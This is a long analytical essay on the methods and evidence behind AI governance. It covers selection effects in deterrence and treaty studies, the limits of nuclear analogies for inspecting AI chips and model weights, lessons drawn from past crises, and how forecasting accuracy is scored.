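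George and Smoke also pointed to a footnote in which Achen and Snidal repeated a colleague's remark that "the rational theory of deterrence" doesn't exist. Achen and Snidal had added that its main conclusions were foreseeable even though the supporting arguments were incomplete, a more lenient standard than the strict inference they demanded from historians. Lebow and Stein went further than George and Smoke and denied that the theory had any empirical foundation.

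George and Smoke were right that an official who faces a particular opponent needs to know more than a general tendency. But equifinality does not resolve the objection about the choice of cases, because a researcher who has identified three routes to failure doesn't know how many states started down each route and still ended up at peace.

### Choosing cases by outcome

The same difficulty arises whenever researchers choose cases by their outcomes. They can find out what those cases have in common, but not whether cases with different outcomes share it.

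*How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (Geddes, 1990) showed how choosing cases by their outcome can mislead a field. Scholars who wanted to explain rapid economic growth often studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. All five countries' governments kept tight control over workers and unions during the years of fastest growth, so many scholars concluded that repressing labour helps an economy to grow.

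To check this, Geddes scored labour repression in each developing country from 1 (unions were free and strikes fairly common) to 4 (unions were illegal or completely controlled by the government, or violence against workers was very severe). She then compared the scores with growth in income per person between 1960 and 1982. Repression seemed to matter a great deal among East Asian countries, where it accounted for 56% of the variation in growth. In a much wider sample of developing countries the figure was 7%, and growth was very slightly slower where repression was greater.

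The East Asian result is more instructive, because it shows that researchers can choose a region without thinking about growth and still, in effect, select countries by outcome. Countries in East Asia grew by an average of 5.2% a year over this period, compared with 2.2% in Latin America and 1.0% in Africa.

Geddes did not claim to have refuted the theory, since a more elaborate test might still find an effect of repression after allowing for other differences between countries. She argued that the five success stories had never supported it. Studies of failed arms control are open to the same mistake. A historian who looked only at failures like the Baruch Plan would find deep distrust between Washington and Moscow every time, but the two governments also distrusted each other in 1963, when they agreed with Britain to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere.

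Choosing cases by outcome can also hide a real cause. Collier and Mahoney illustrate this with invented data in which each extra point of civic involvement adds 0.77 points to a regional government's expected performance. If a researcher studies only governments that score at least 120 for performance, the apparent effect falls to 0.18.

This happens because the cut-off admits different kinds of government at each level of civic involvement. On Collier and Mahoney's figures, a region with a civic score of 180 has an expected performance of 154, so its government gets into the sample without any special advantage. A region with a civic score of 60 has an expected performance of only 62, so its government gets in only if something else, such as an exceptional leader, adds another 58 points. The researcher is therefore comparing ordinary governments in very civic regions with exceptional governments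 elsewhere, and civic involvement seems hardly to matter.

Collier and Mahoney do not rule out studying extreme cases. Whether a sample is biased depends on what the researcher wants to explain and which other cases belong in the comparison, and experts often disagree about both. Random selection, the usual remedy in statistics, can do as much harm as good when a study covers only a few cases. They also cite Ronald Rogowski, who observed that some of the most influential studies in the field broke the rules of case selection and still produced valuable findings.

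Researchers can partly correct for selection effects by adding cases where the outcome didn't occur. In her book on the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions, Theda Skocpol looked at Prussia and Japan, which faced foreign threats at least as severe as France's but had no revolution. Geddes considers this a better design than studying only cases where the outcome occurred. Process tracing can help too, although it cannot show how often a cause leads to the same result.

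### Why credible threats can seem to fail

Governments' decisions determine much of which crises enter the record, before researchers choose any cases to study. Fearon argues that this selection explains why the two counts of deterrence differ so widely.

Suppose a challenger considering whether to start a crisis expects to gain V if the defender gives way and lose C if the defender resists, and puts the probability of resistance at r. Starting the crisis is worthwhile only if (1 − r)V is greater than rC. The challenger must value the prize at more than a quarter of the loss from resistance if r is 20%, and at more than four times that loss if r is 80%. States that challenge a defender with a strong reputation for resisting therefore tend to be those that want the prize very badly.

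Now suppose that 100 defenders are credible, meaning that others expect them to fight, and 100 are doubtful. Only 10 of the credible defenders are challenged, compared with 60 of the doubtful ones. Every challenged defender responds with a threat. The challengers of credible defenders expected resistance before they began, so they learn little from the threat, and only 2 of the 10 back down. Many challengers of doubtful defenders hoped for an easy win, and 40 of the 60 back down when they meet resistance.

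| | Credible defenders | Doubtful defenders | All defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Face a challenge | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Challenger backs down after a threat | 2 | 40 | 42 |
| Challenger attacks | 8 | 20 | 28 |
| Share of threats that succeed | 20% | 67% | 60% |
| Avoid an attack | 92 | 80 | 172 |

Credible defenders avoid attack in 92 cases out of 100, and doubtful defenders in only 80. But a researcher who studied only the crises would conclude that threats from doubtful defenders work more than three times as often as those from credible defenders. Most of the benefit of being credible comes before a crisis starts, when there is no event for a historian to study.

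These invented numbers also reproduce the original puzzle. Across all 70 crises, threats succeed 60% of the time, close to Huth and Russett's 59%. Counting only credible threats leaves ten crises and two successes, the same as Lebow and Stein found.

General deterrence means preventing a challenge, and immediate deterrence means preventing an attack after a challenge. Fearon argues that evidence about immediate deterrence is a poor guide to general deterrence, and can even suggest the opposite of the truth. In any particular crisis, a more credible threat should make an attack less likely. When researchers compare different crises, however, credible threats can seem more likely to fail, because the credible defenders are facing more determined opponents.

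This filter works only if a state can lose something by making a threat. Fearon thinks the loss is usually political, because leaders who threaten force and then back down look weak to their own public or ruling party. A state that isn't prepared to fight is more likely to back down, so it has more reason to stay out of the crisis.

### How well the evidence fits

Fearon's main historical example is the July crisis of 1914, in which Austria and Germany held different expectations about three possible opponents. Austrian leaders were almost certain that Serbia would fight. When Serbia mobilised its army, they believed the signal and went ahead anyway. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, seems to have thought Russia about as likely to fight as not. Russia's military preparations soon convinced him that it would, but he set about making sure that Russia got the blame for the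 war.

German leaders considered British intervention the least likely of the three, and some hoped until the last day that Britain would stay out. Yet after a fairly clear British warning reached Berlin on the night of 29 July, Bethmann cabled Vienna twice to urge restraint. By then, Austria was too committed to reverse course quickly. The British threat may therefore have had the best chance of working if it had come earlier, even though German leaders found it the least believable.

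A dispute over Venezuela's debts, which Fearon dates to 1903, fits the same pattern. German diplomats had made inquiries in Washington and expected no resistance when Germany used warships to press its demands. President Theodore Roosevelt gathered a large fleet in the Caribbean, and Germany accepted arbitration, although historians still dispute how serious his threats were.

Fearon chose these examples himself, and he admits that the British one depends on a guess about what an earlier warning would have achieved. His check of Huth's data is more persuasive. He looked for facts that a challenger could have known before the crisis and that helped predict whether the defender would fight. Defenders were more likely to fight for allies and nearby countries, and their threats to protect these countries failed more often. When a defender and the threatened country had exchanged weapons or other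 military goods, the defender was less likely to fight but its threats succeeded more often. Trade was the exception, since defenders were more likely to fight for their larger trading partners but also more likely to deter attacks on them.

Three of the four indicators therefore support Fearon. The drop from 34 successes in 58 crises to two in ten is weaker support, because it may have a simpler explanation. Huth and Russett may have credited some defenders with deterring challengers that never meant to attack. Removing those crises would lower the success rate even if challengers paid no attention to a defender's reputation.

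Fearon replies that a threat can succeed even when no attack was imminent, because without the threat the weaker country might have given the challenger much of what it wanted in order to avoid a war. This is plausible, but it makes success harder to define. The researcher has to estimate concessions that were never made and decide how large they would have had to be to count. Lebow and Stein implicitly set a higher threshold than Huth and Russett, and Fearon finds nothing in the standard theory that could settle which was right.

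### High compliance with easy treaties

Treaties create a similar problem, because governments write the terms they will later have to keep. Most states obey most of their treaties most of the time. Abram Chayes, Antonia Handler Chayes and other legal scholars took this as a sign that penalties matter little. In their view, states usually break a treaty because its terms are unclear or they lack the means to carry it out, so clearer rules and practical help are the best response.

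George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom disputed this in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996). They argued that states may comply because their treaties require so little of them. They judged an agreement by its depth, which is how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

Suppose ten similar countries would each cut their emissions by 10% without any treaty. A treaty requiring a 10% cut would achieve perfect compliance without affecting emissions. If a treaty instead required a 30% cut, and six countries made it while the other four still cut only 10%, compliance would be 60% but the average cut would rise to 22%. A ranking by compliance would therefore place the first treaty above the second, although only the second reduced emissions further.

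Downs and his co-authors based their argument on the prisoner's dilemma. The more each side gives up under an agreement, the more it can usually gain by cheating, so more demanding agreements need stronger penalties. Negotiators who know they cannot agree on penalties will tend to write undemanding treaties, and states will keep them. A researcher may then observe that states comply very well with treaties that lack penalties and wrongly infer that they would comply just as well with demanding treaties that lacked them.

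Models of environmental treaties suggest a related trade-off between how many countries join and how much they do. In a review of research on participation in these treaties, Bellelli, Aftab and Scarpa note that standard models produce wide participation only when the targets are low. A long list of signatories can therefore be a poor measure of success, for much the same reason as a high rate of compliance.

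This argument does not prove that a particular treaty is shallow, because that requires an estimate of what its members would have done without it, which is as difficult here as it was for the Baruch Plan. An undemanding treaty may also be a first step towards a demanding one. But the argument is a reason to ask whether agreements on AI require their members to change what they do. The six executives who signed the White House accord, for example, could keep every promise in it without developing AI any more slowly.

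### Measuring what treaties achieve

Statistical studies try to measure a treaty's effects directly, for instance by comparing members with non-members or the same countries before and after they join. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) combined the results of many such studies in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*. They searched 24,096 records and found 224 studies of treaties between more than two countries. Only about 82 of these gave enough detail to include in the combined analysis, according to co-author Mathieu Poirier in Nautilus' *Do international treaties work?*. Those studies provided 199 estimates for 53 treaties.

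The outcomes ranged from trade to torture, so Hoffman and colleagues put the estimates on a common scale by converting each to a Z-statistic. This is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, which measures the estimate's uncertainty. A Z-statistic above about 2 or below about −2 would be unlikely to arise by chance alone.

Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security had no measurable effect on average. Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* reports that some of the largest improvements in social conditions came with a trade treaty, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which studies linked to less child labour. The worst results were for the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which studies linked to more child labour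 and worse human rights practices.

A promise to protect children is unlikely to have caused governments to mistreat them. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign such treaties for the diplomatic rewards, because they face few consequences for breaking them. If so, governments that were already likely to behave badly select themselves into the treaty. A treaty can also draw attention to abuses that previously went unreported, which makes a country's record look worse even if its behaviour hasn't changed.

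Selection can just as easily make a treaty look more effective than it is, when the countries that join already meant to do what it requires. Hoffman and colleagues rated only two studies at serious risk of bias, which seems too few given that governments choose which treaties to join. Combining many studies reduces random error but doesn't remove a bias that most of them share.

Another difficulty with the common scale is that a Z-statistic depends on how much data a study has as well as how large the effect is. With four times as many independent observations, the standard error would fall by about half, so the same effect would have a Z-statistic about twice as large. Studies of trade often use pairs of countries, and 150 countries form 11,175 pairs, whereas a study of torture in those countries has at most 150 national records for each year. Trade treaties may therefore do better on this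 scale partly because trade studies have more data.

The headline that treaties have mostly failed also overstates the evidence. Poirier and Hoffman write that many treaties outside trade either have not worked or have not been studied rigorously enough to show a benefit, which are very different situations. The 53 treaties are also an unrepresentative sample of the more than 250,000 that exist, since scholars tend to study prominent treaties with good data.

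Specialists in human rights also disagree about the effects of treaties. Simmons (2009), in *Mobilizing for Human Rights*, argued that human rights law has helped in much of the world, through people within each country who have a stake in their rights. This mechanism would work best where citizens can organise and go to court, so an average over all members could hide its effect. Chilton and Posner (2018) were more sceptical, and warned that rights may have improved because of long-term trends that the treaties did not cause.

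### The weak case on enforcement

Hoffman and colleagues' most useful claim for anyone designing an agreement is that enforcement, including financial sanctions and expulsion, was the only feature they examined that seemed able to make treaties outside trade and finance more effective. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference.

The published protocol, *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, shows that the researchers had planned to compare treaties by enforcement before they saw the results. This makes it less likely that they picked out a pattern that appeared by chance. However, the protocol counted "naming and shaming" as enforcement, alongside penalties and fines, so it did not draw quite the same line between pressure and punishment.

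A more serious weakness is that few of the treaties have any enforcement. Down To Earth's *More harm than good* reports it in nine of the 20 trade and finance treaties, two of the five environmental treaties, and none of the other 28. Outside trade and finance, the finding therefore depends on two environmental treaties, and anything else that sets them apart from the remaining 31 could explain why they did better. Enforcement may well matter, as Downs and his co-authors argued on theoretical grounds, but two treaties add little evidence for their argument.

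Hoffman and colleagues also found larger effects in studies that measured them from signing than in studies that measured them from ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiating a treaty may change governments' behaviour more than the legal obligations do. Governments may also sign when they are already about to change, so the timing alone does not prove that negotiation caused the change.

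The result on transparency is weak evidence against embedded evaluators at AI companies, because the comparison is poor. A state that learns of torture in another country does not usually respond by torturing its own citizens, so information alone puts little pressure on the offender. A developer that catches its rival racing, however, can start racing too, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Trade agreements are closer to the AI case, because a country can answer a new tariff with one of its own, but Poirier and Hoffman's results for transparency exclude trade treaties.

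## Carrying lessons from nuclear history to AI

A correct explanation of a past case can still be a poor guide to a new one. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, found man-made uranium particles at three undeclared sites in Iran. They could do this because processing uranium scatters distinctive particles. The same method wouldn't help anyone find a secret data centre, because computer chips don't scatter such particles.

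To apply a lesson from nuclear history to AI, an analyst has to identify the conditions that produced the nuclear outcome and then check whether each of them holds for AI. Better historical research can help identify those conditions, but checking whether they hold for AI requires evidence about AI.

### Forty-three studies of the nuclear analogy

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI governance from nuclear history. She searched two databases of academic journals, an archive of preprints and the web for works in English, then followed up their references. Each work had to be mainly about AI risks or governance and draw explicitly on nuclear technology, strategy or institutions. She left out works that didn't engage closely with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations, or only argued for extending existing agreements to AI.

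She sorted the works into four problem areas:

- **Early development of a transformative technology.** Toby Ord, for example, infers from Soviet spying on the wartime bomb project that AI developers cannot count on a long enough lead to leave safety work until the end.
- **International security and strategy.** Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors adapt mutual assured destruction into "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which states deter each other from seeking dominance by threatening to attack AI infrastructure.
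- **International institutions and agreements.** The IAEA is a particularly common model here.
- **Domestic safety regulation.** One proposal borrows a rule from nuclear power, that developers must show in advance that certain risks stay below a set threshold.

Her criteria create a selection effect because they exclude researchers who studied nuclear history, decided it had nothing to teach about AI and so recommended nothing. The 43 works can show how people use the analogy, but not how often it is useful.

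### Concepts, warnings and wider options

Hatz argues that critics who list the differences between AI and nuclear weapons overlook many of the analogy's uses. It can supply concepts for analysing rivalry, warnings about what won't work, and a wider range of options to consider. In her view, none of these uses requires as close a similarity as copying a nuclear policy would, and the differences can themselves be instructive.

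She is right about concepts. Strategists can borrow the idea of deterrence, just as game theorists can apply the prisoner's dilemma to companies that don't resemble prisoners. But this doesn't show that deterrence would work for AI. Mutual assured destruction deters an attack because the victim could still retaliate. In the AI version, a country would have to discover a rival's project before it succeeded, be able to disable it, and accept the risk of war. Nuclear history raises the question of whether a country would meet these conditions, but can't answer it.

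A warning that a policy will fail for AI because it failed for the atomic bomb is a prediction. It requires the two cases to be as similar as a recommendation would, at least in whatever caused the failure. Ord's warning is fairly strong because if wartime military secrecy could not keep spies out, a company with looser security probably can't either. But it still depends on rivals wanting AI secrets as badly as they wanted those of the atomic bomb, and being able to use them as quickly.

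Hatz's own example, by contrast, does not depend on what happened in nuclear history. Many scholars doubt that an "IAEA for AI" would work, because software is intangible and changes quickly. All the evidence for this warning is about software, and nuclear inspection provides only a useful list of things to check.

Using nuclear history to suggest more options for AI requires less similarity between the two technologies than any other use of that history. The Baruch Plan, for instance, makes it easier to propose international control of AI, whether or not such control would work. An analogy between very different technologies can therefore be a good source of ideas, but the ideas still need testing.

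### Inspecting uranium and inspecting chips

The most carefully developed lesson concerns inspection. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) asked whether inspectors could check the training of large AI models the way they check compliance with nuclear treaties. He did most of this research as a contractor for OpenAI.

Under non-proliferation treaties, states declare how much nuclear material they have and where it is. Inspectors measure it, compare the result with the accounts, and install seals and cameras. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft AI treaty with commentary, the nuclear system includes over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. To find undeclared sites, the IAEA relies heavily on tips from national intelligence agencies, which it can check through visits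 and environmental samples.

Baker found that in about 50 years no state had tried to divert a significant quantity of material from a declared facility under the IAEA's standard inspections. But Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities that those inspections missed. Iraq ran its programme in buildings next to declared ones, and other countries learned how advanced it was only after defeating Iraq in 1991. Declared sites may therefore have a clean record partly because states that cheated did so elsewhere. Many states have since given inspectors wider powers to look for secret sites. Baker knows of no major failure under this stronger system, but he calls it nearly untested.

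The conditions that make uranium inspection feasible hold unevenly for AI:

| Condition for uranium | AI chips | Model weights and software |
|---|---|---|
| It is physical and hard to produce | Holds | Fails: copying is cheap |
| Dangerous use requires large facilities | Holds for training the largest models | Fails: running a model takes much less computing power than training it |
| It can give itself away at a distance | Partly holds: chips are not radioactive, but big data centres use a lot of power and give off heat | Fails |
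| Inspectors can measure what is there | Partly holds: they can count chips, but not see what the chips did last month | Fails: finding one copy does not rule out others |
| Its form hints at its purpose | Fails: the same chips can do permitted and banned work | Fails: one model has many uses |

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) likens a chip to a centrifuge, the machine that enriches uranium, and a data centre to an enrichment plant. It reports that each of the dual-use goods controlled by the main group of nuclear exporters has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas some steps in making advanced chips depend on a single company. New chips should therefore be easier to trace from the factory than nuclear equipment is.

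The comparison is weaker for measuring output. A centrifuge produces uranium that inspectors can weigh, but computing time leaves nothing behind unless somebody records how it was used. A data centre with 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, could perform about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations in 30 days. Because chips spend much of their time waiting for data, the owner could plausibly declare a training run that used 40% of this capacity, or about 10²⁵ operations. If the chips actually ran at 50%, the owner would have 2.6 × 10²⁴ undeclared operations a month, enough to train a second model of the same size in secret within four months.

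Inspectors would therefore need tamper-proof records or a very good estimate of how efficiently the chips should run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a later study by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), lists that estimate among the problems still to solve. It describes six largely independent ways to check large-scale use of chips: security features in the chips, devices that intercept data passing between them, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The three that rely on people could start soon, but nobody knows how effective they would be. Cheats could probably get around the three technical methods until much more research is done.

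That research may take too long. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 hardware mechanisms and found that those most needed for checking treaties were the least mature. Meters built into chips, for instance, might take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy from data such as power consumption and network traffic, but only where nobody was trying to hide it. The draft treaty avoids this problem by requiring owners to switch off any chips whose use inspectors cannot verify. Idle chips are much easier to check, but states accepted nuclear inspections partly because they could keep their power stations running.

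Baker is cautiously optimistic. He argues that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties of inspecting chips would be no worse than those states overcame in nuclear arms control. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their missile bases were, and later let inspectors count warheads under soft covers that hid their design. His rough calculations suggest that inspecting data centres would cost about the same as nuclear inspections, or less.

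This is good evidence that governments will sometimes tolerate intrusive inspectors. It is weaker support for the overall conclusion, because Baker matches each difficulty with whichever nuclear agreement addressed a similar one. The superpowers revealed their bases under one set of treaties, and inspectors regularly visited civilian nuclear plants under another. An AI treaty might have to overcome all the difficulties at once. Nuclear history also can't show that the new devices will work. Baker treats this as something to achieve beforehand rather than something the analogy proves.

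### Where the comparison breaks down

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model. Weights have no close nuclear equivalent, because they are a finished product, while someone who steals a bomb design still has to obtain uranium or plutonium, which has often proved too difficult. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* therefore treats the public release of weights as a serious threat to any system of control based on chips.

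Inspecting chips can slow the creation of new models, but it does much less to stop existing ones from spreading. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers it most promising to keep a model's weights in a few monitored places, protected even from the developer's own staff. These protections have to be in place before anyone releases or steals the weights. Controlling chips still has some value after a release or theft. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that anyone who wanted to use AI to automate banned research would probably need unmonitored chips as well as the weights.

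The same study also proposes stopping important algorithms and data from spreading, and cites an American precedent. Under the "born secret" doctrine, information about the design of nuclear weapons is classified from the moment someone thinks of it. The precedent shows that such a law is possible, but it covers a field with few legitimate private uses, whereas AI companies use their algorithms in products they sell all over the world.

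Inspectors would face a further problem if a treaty limited what models can do rather than how many chips may train them. Nuclear inspectors can measure how enriched a sample of uranium is, but no test can yet establish the upper limit of a model's abilities. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) warns that, unless someone solves this problem, an IAEA for AI would copy the IAEA's structure without the knowledge that makes its work possible.

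### Four technologies and four lessons

Comparing AI with a different technology can lead to a different conclusion, even when the history is accurate. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for RAND, compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Vermeer chose these four mainly because influential people were already proposing to govern AI in similar ways. The table applies each history to the question of whether governments should restrict the release of powerful models' weights.

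| Comparison | What happened | Lesson for model weights | What would have to be true of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | Only ten states acquired nuclear weapons, though President Kennedy had feared 15 to 25 by the 1970s | Restrict them | Grave dangers that rivals recognise, and physical assets that governments can control |
| The internet | The US government paid for early research, then left standards to open, private bodies | Allow release | Little danger to safety or national security |
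| Encryption | The United States restricted exports, but determined users got strong encryption anyway | Don't rely on controlling copies | Software that spreads easily and has many commercial uses |
| Genetic engineering | Scientists paused risky experiments, agreed on rules in 1975 and resumed | Let researchers agree on limits first | A community that agrees on the dangers |

Encryption is the least familiar of these cases and probably the most relevant to model weights. Until the 1970s, it was almost entirely a government matter. When academics invented new methods suited to commercial use, the National Security Agency tried to cut off their research funding, and the government went on to treat strong encryption as a munition. American software companies lost sales to foreign competitors. Developers also built deliberately weak encryption into technical standards so that products could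 be exported, and researchers were still finding related security holes in 2023. The National Academies criticised the export controls in a 1996 report, and the government dropped most of them within a few years.

Vermeer argues that the right historical model for governing AI depends on how AI turns out. If it is dangerous, expensive to develop and dependent on hardware that governments can control, nuclear governance is a useful model. If it poses little danger, the internet is a better one. If it is dangerous but cheap, he prefers the geneticists' approach and warns against repeating the mistakes made with encryption.

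This is an improvement, because people can investigate how expensive and dangerous AI is. It also means that the conclusions depend more on evidence about AI than on the historical case. A model may also move from one category to another. Improvements in chips and algorithms gradually give many others abilities that only a few rich developers could afford before. Controls modelled on nuclear governance might then work for only a few years, so governments would need to decide in advance how to use that time.

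Vermeer doubted in 2024 that a moratorium could succeed, because AI researchers did not agree on the risks and had promptly ignored a call for one the year before. The heads of several leading companies have since backed a slower pace, which makes the comparison with the pause in genetic engineering more plausible. But academic and industrial laboratories everywhere observed that pause, while Anthropic's six-week delay does not bind any other company.

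*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) deliberately relies mainly on nuclear arms control because the dangers are comparably grave, people in AI already know the concepts, and further comparisons would fragment the argument. These are reasonable grounds for choosing an illustration, but they don't make the lesson more likely to be true. For example, how bad a disaster would be has little bearing on whether inspectors could prevent it.

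Comparing several agreements helps, but researchers still need to examine causes. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) studied five security agreements and concluded that verification is essential. Its main cautionary example is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no formal inspections. The Soviet Union secretly violated the convention until defectors exposed the programme. But germs are much harder to inspect than missiles or reactors, because a small laboratory can grow a large quantity from a tiny sample. That difficulty could explain both why the convention lacks inspectors and why the violation stayed hidden, so inspectors might have helped less than the comparison suggests. Model weights are more like germs than uranium in how hard they are to inspect.

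### Learning from crises instead of technologies

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) chose the cases in their Chatham House study, *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, by type of event rather than type of technology. They looked in detail at the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry cyberattack of 2017 and the COVID-19 pandemic, partly because the responses differed. They argue that a crisis is more likely to lead to effective governance if people see it as a shared threat, somebody has legitimate authority to act, institutions for cooperation already exist, and the main parties' interests are aligned.

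Each crisis suggests a different plan for AI. In the financial crisis, all the major economies were suffering at once, and central banks and finance ministries acted quickly with powers they mostly already had. That suggests setting up authorities now and giving them emergency powers. WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day, until an independent researcher stopped it by registering a web address. Informal networks of experts handled much of the response. Britain reformed its own arrangements afterwards, but little international governance followed because no institution had jurisdiction.

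COVID-19 is the hardest case to reconcile with the hope that a disaster will bring countries together. The World Health Organization already had emergency procedures, and official figures record more than 7 million deaths, yet governments largely acted on their own. Existing institutions and a shared threat were evidently not enough to make them coordinate. With three cases and four factors, the study cannot establish which factor mattered most. The financial comparison also depends on harm that falls on all the major powers, whereas an AI accident that crippled one country's leading developer might look like an opportunity to its rival.

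Nuclear history supports one of Wilkinson and colleagues' recommendations, to create institutions and legal powers before a crisis. After the discovery of Iraq's programme, the IAEA could begin environmental sampling under powers it already had but had not been using. Powers that national legislatures had to ratify took years longer, and fewer countries have accepted them. Banking and nuclear inspection have little else in common, so finding the same lesson in both is more persuasive than finding it in two cases from the same field.

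### How leaders misuse analogies

Political leaders rarely compare cases this carefully. The historian Ernest May studied American foreign policy from the Second World War to Vietnam in *"Lessons" of the Past* (1973), and concluded that officials ordinarily use history badly. They use the first parallel that comes to mind, do not look for others, and seldom ask how that parallel might mislead them. When North Korea invaded the South in 1950, for example, President Truman thought of the aggression that democracies had failed to stop in the 1930s. Choosing nuclear history because it is already familiar to people in AI is close to the habit May described.

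In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong used declassified documents and interviews to examine the American decisions of 1965 to bomb North Vietnam and send ground troops to the South. He showed how officials relied on historical comparisons to judge the stakes, the chances of success and the dangers of each option. The Korean War was especially influential, leading officials to think that intervention could succeed, but also that too much force might bring in China, as it had in 1950.

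Khong argues that analogies helped shape American policy in Vietnam, and that leaders did not just use them to sell a policy they had already chosen. His evidence is that officials used the same comparisons in private, and that the memory of Chinese intervention in Korea helps explain why President Johnson escalated gradually instead of striking hard at once. This is persuasive for Vietnam, but it cannot show how often analogies lead to bad decisions, because Khong chose a war that most people regard as a disaster.

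In 1964 George Ball, a senior State Department official, argued that Vietnam differed from Korea. South Korea had had a stable government and faced an open invasion, he said, while South Vietnam had a weak government and faced an insurgency. His colleagues were not persuaded. Khong explains this with psychological research, which finds that people tend to pick analogies for their surface similarities and then discount evidence that doesn't fit.

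May and the political scientist Richard Neustadt proposed safeguards in *Thinking in Time* (1986). Before using an analogy, officials should write down what they know about the present situation, what is unclear and what they are presuming. Then they should list the similarities and differences between the two cases. They should also ask what new facts would change their minds. Russell Alexander, a public health expert, raised this question in 1976, when the US government was considering mass vaccination against swine flu. Officials who remembered the 1918 pandemic went ahead without answering it. They vaccinated more than 40 million people, but no pandemic occurred.

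Baker's study includes such a list. He counts chips' concentrated supply chain and lack of environmental traces as differences from uranium, and leaves open whether inspecting AI would require more sensitive information. Because a list gives every difference the same weight, the analyst also has to say which ones affected the outcome. For chips, Alexander's question has fairly clear answers. Confidence in inspections should fall if developers learn to train leading models on chips scattered across many small sites, or if the weights of a dangerous model leak. Another safeguard is to consider several past cases. Forecasters have turned this into a formal procedure called structured analogies, and researchers have tested its accuracy.

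## Expert judgement and forecasting tournaments

An expert who forecasts an agreement may draw on history, theory and inside knowledge at once, and often can't say how much each contributed. Researchers can still measure the forecast's accuracy by comparing it with what happens, if the expert was precise enough.

### Turning judgement into a score

Forecasts in words are rarely precise enough to act on or check. In 1961, the US joint chiefs of staff put the chance that an invasion of Cuba would succeed at roughly 30%, but told President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success". Kennedy approved the invasion, which failed at the Bay of Pigs. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* quotes Sam Altman's prediction in January 2025 that AGI (artificial general intelligence) would "probably" arrive during Trump's term. This is hard to check because "probably" could mean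 55% or 95%, and people disagree about what counts as AGI.

A resolvable question specifies in advance what will count as a yes, and by when. The forecaster answers with a probability, p. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, (p − o)², where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, while someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

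Forecasters do best on this measure by giving their honest opinion. Someone who believes that an event is 70% likely can expect to score 0.21 by saying so (0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49). Claiming certainty would worsen the expected score to 0.30, and saying 50% would worsen it to 0.25.

If a question has several possible answers, the score is the sum of the squared differences. In 2025, Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, asked when the United States and China would reach an agreement. Any signed agreement or joint statement counted, as long as both governments publicly acknowledged it. The two governments reached one in the earliest of the four possible periods.

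| Possible answer | Crowd's final forecast | Outcome | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 25 July 2025 | 51% | 1 | 0.2401 |
| 25 July to 18 September | 35% | 0 | 0.1225 |
| 19 September to 13 November | 11% | 0 | 0.0121 |
| Later | 3% | 0 | 0.0009 |
| Brier score | | | 0.3756 |

This version of the score runs from 0 to 2, and assigning 25% to each answer would have scored 0.75. The crowd did better, but one question isn't enough to distinguish skill from luck. Over many questions, researchers can check whether events that a forecaster called 70% likely happen about 70% of the time.

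Combining forecasts usually makes them more accurate. Suppose three people put the chance of an event at 90%, 60% and 30%, and it happens. Their scores are 0.01, 0.16 and 0.49, an average of 0.22, but their average forecast of 60% scores 0.16. The average forecast never scores worse than the forecasters do on average, because some of their errors cancel out. Many projects use the median instead, since a few extreme answers can't move it far. Neither method corrects an error that everybody shares. If the three had said 30%, 20% and 10%, their average forecast would have scored 0.64, hardly better than their average score of 0.65.

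### Tetlock's experts

In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going and what would happen next. Harford (2026) recalls in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that this raised the question of what "expert" meant. Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living, and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005).

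Many of Tetlock's questions had three possible answers, such as whether a country's defence spending would rise, fall or stay about the same. The experts did worse than they would have by giving each answer a one-third chance, and simple rules that extrapolated from the past did better. Specialists were barely more accurate than well-informed people from other fields. Tetlock also found that "hedgehogs", who explained everything with one big idea, were less accurate than "foxes", who combined many ideas and doubted all of them. Other researchers have reported that unaided experts also did poorly when forecasting the outcomes of particular conflicts.

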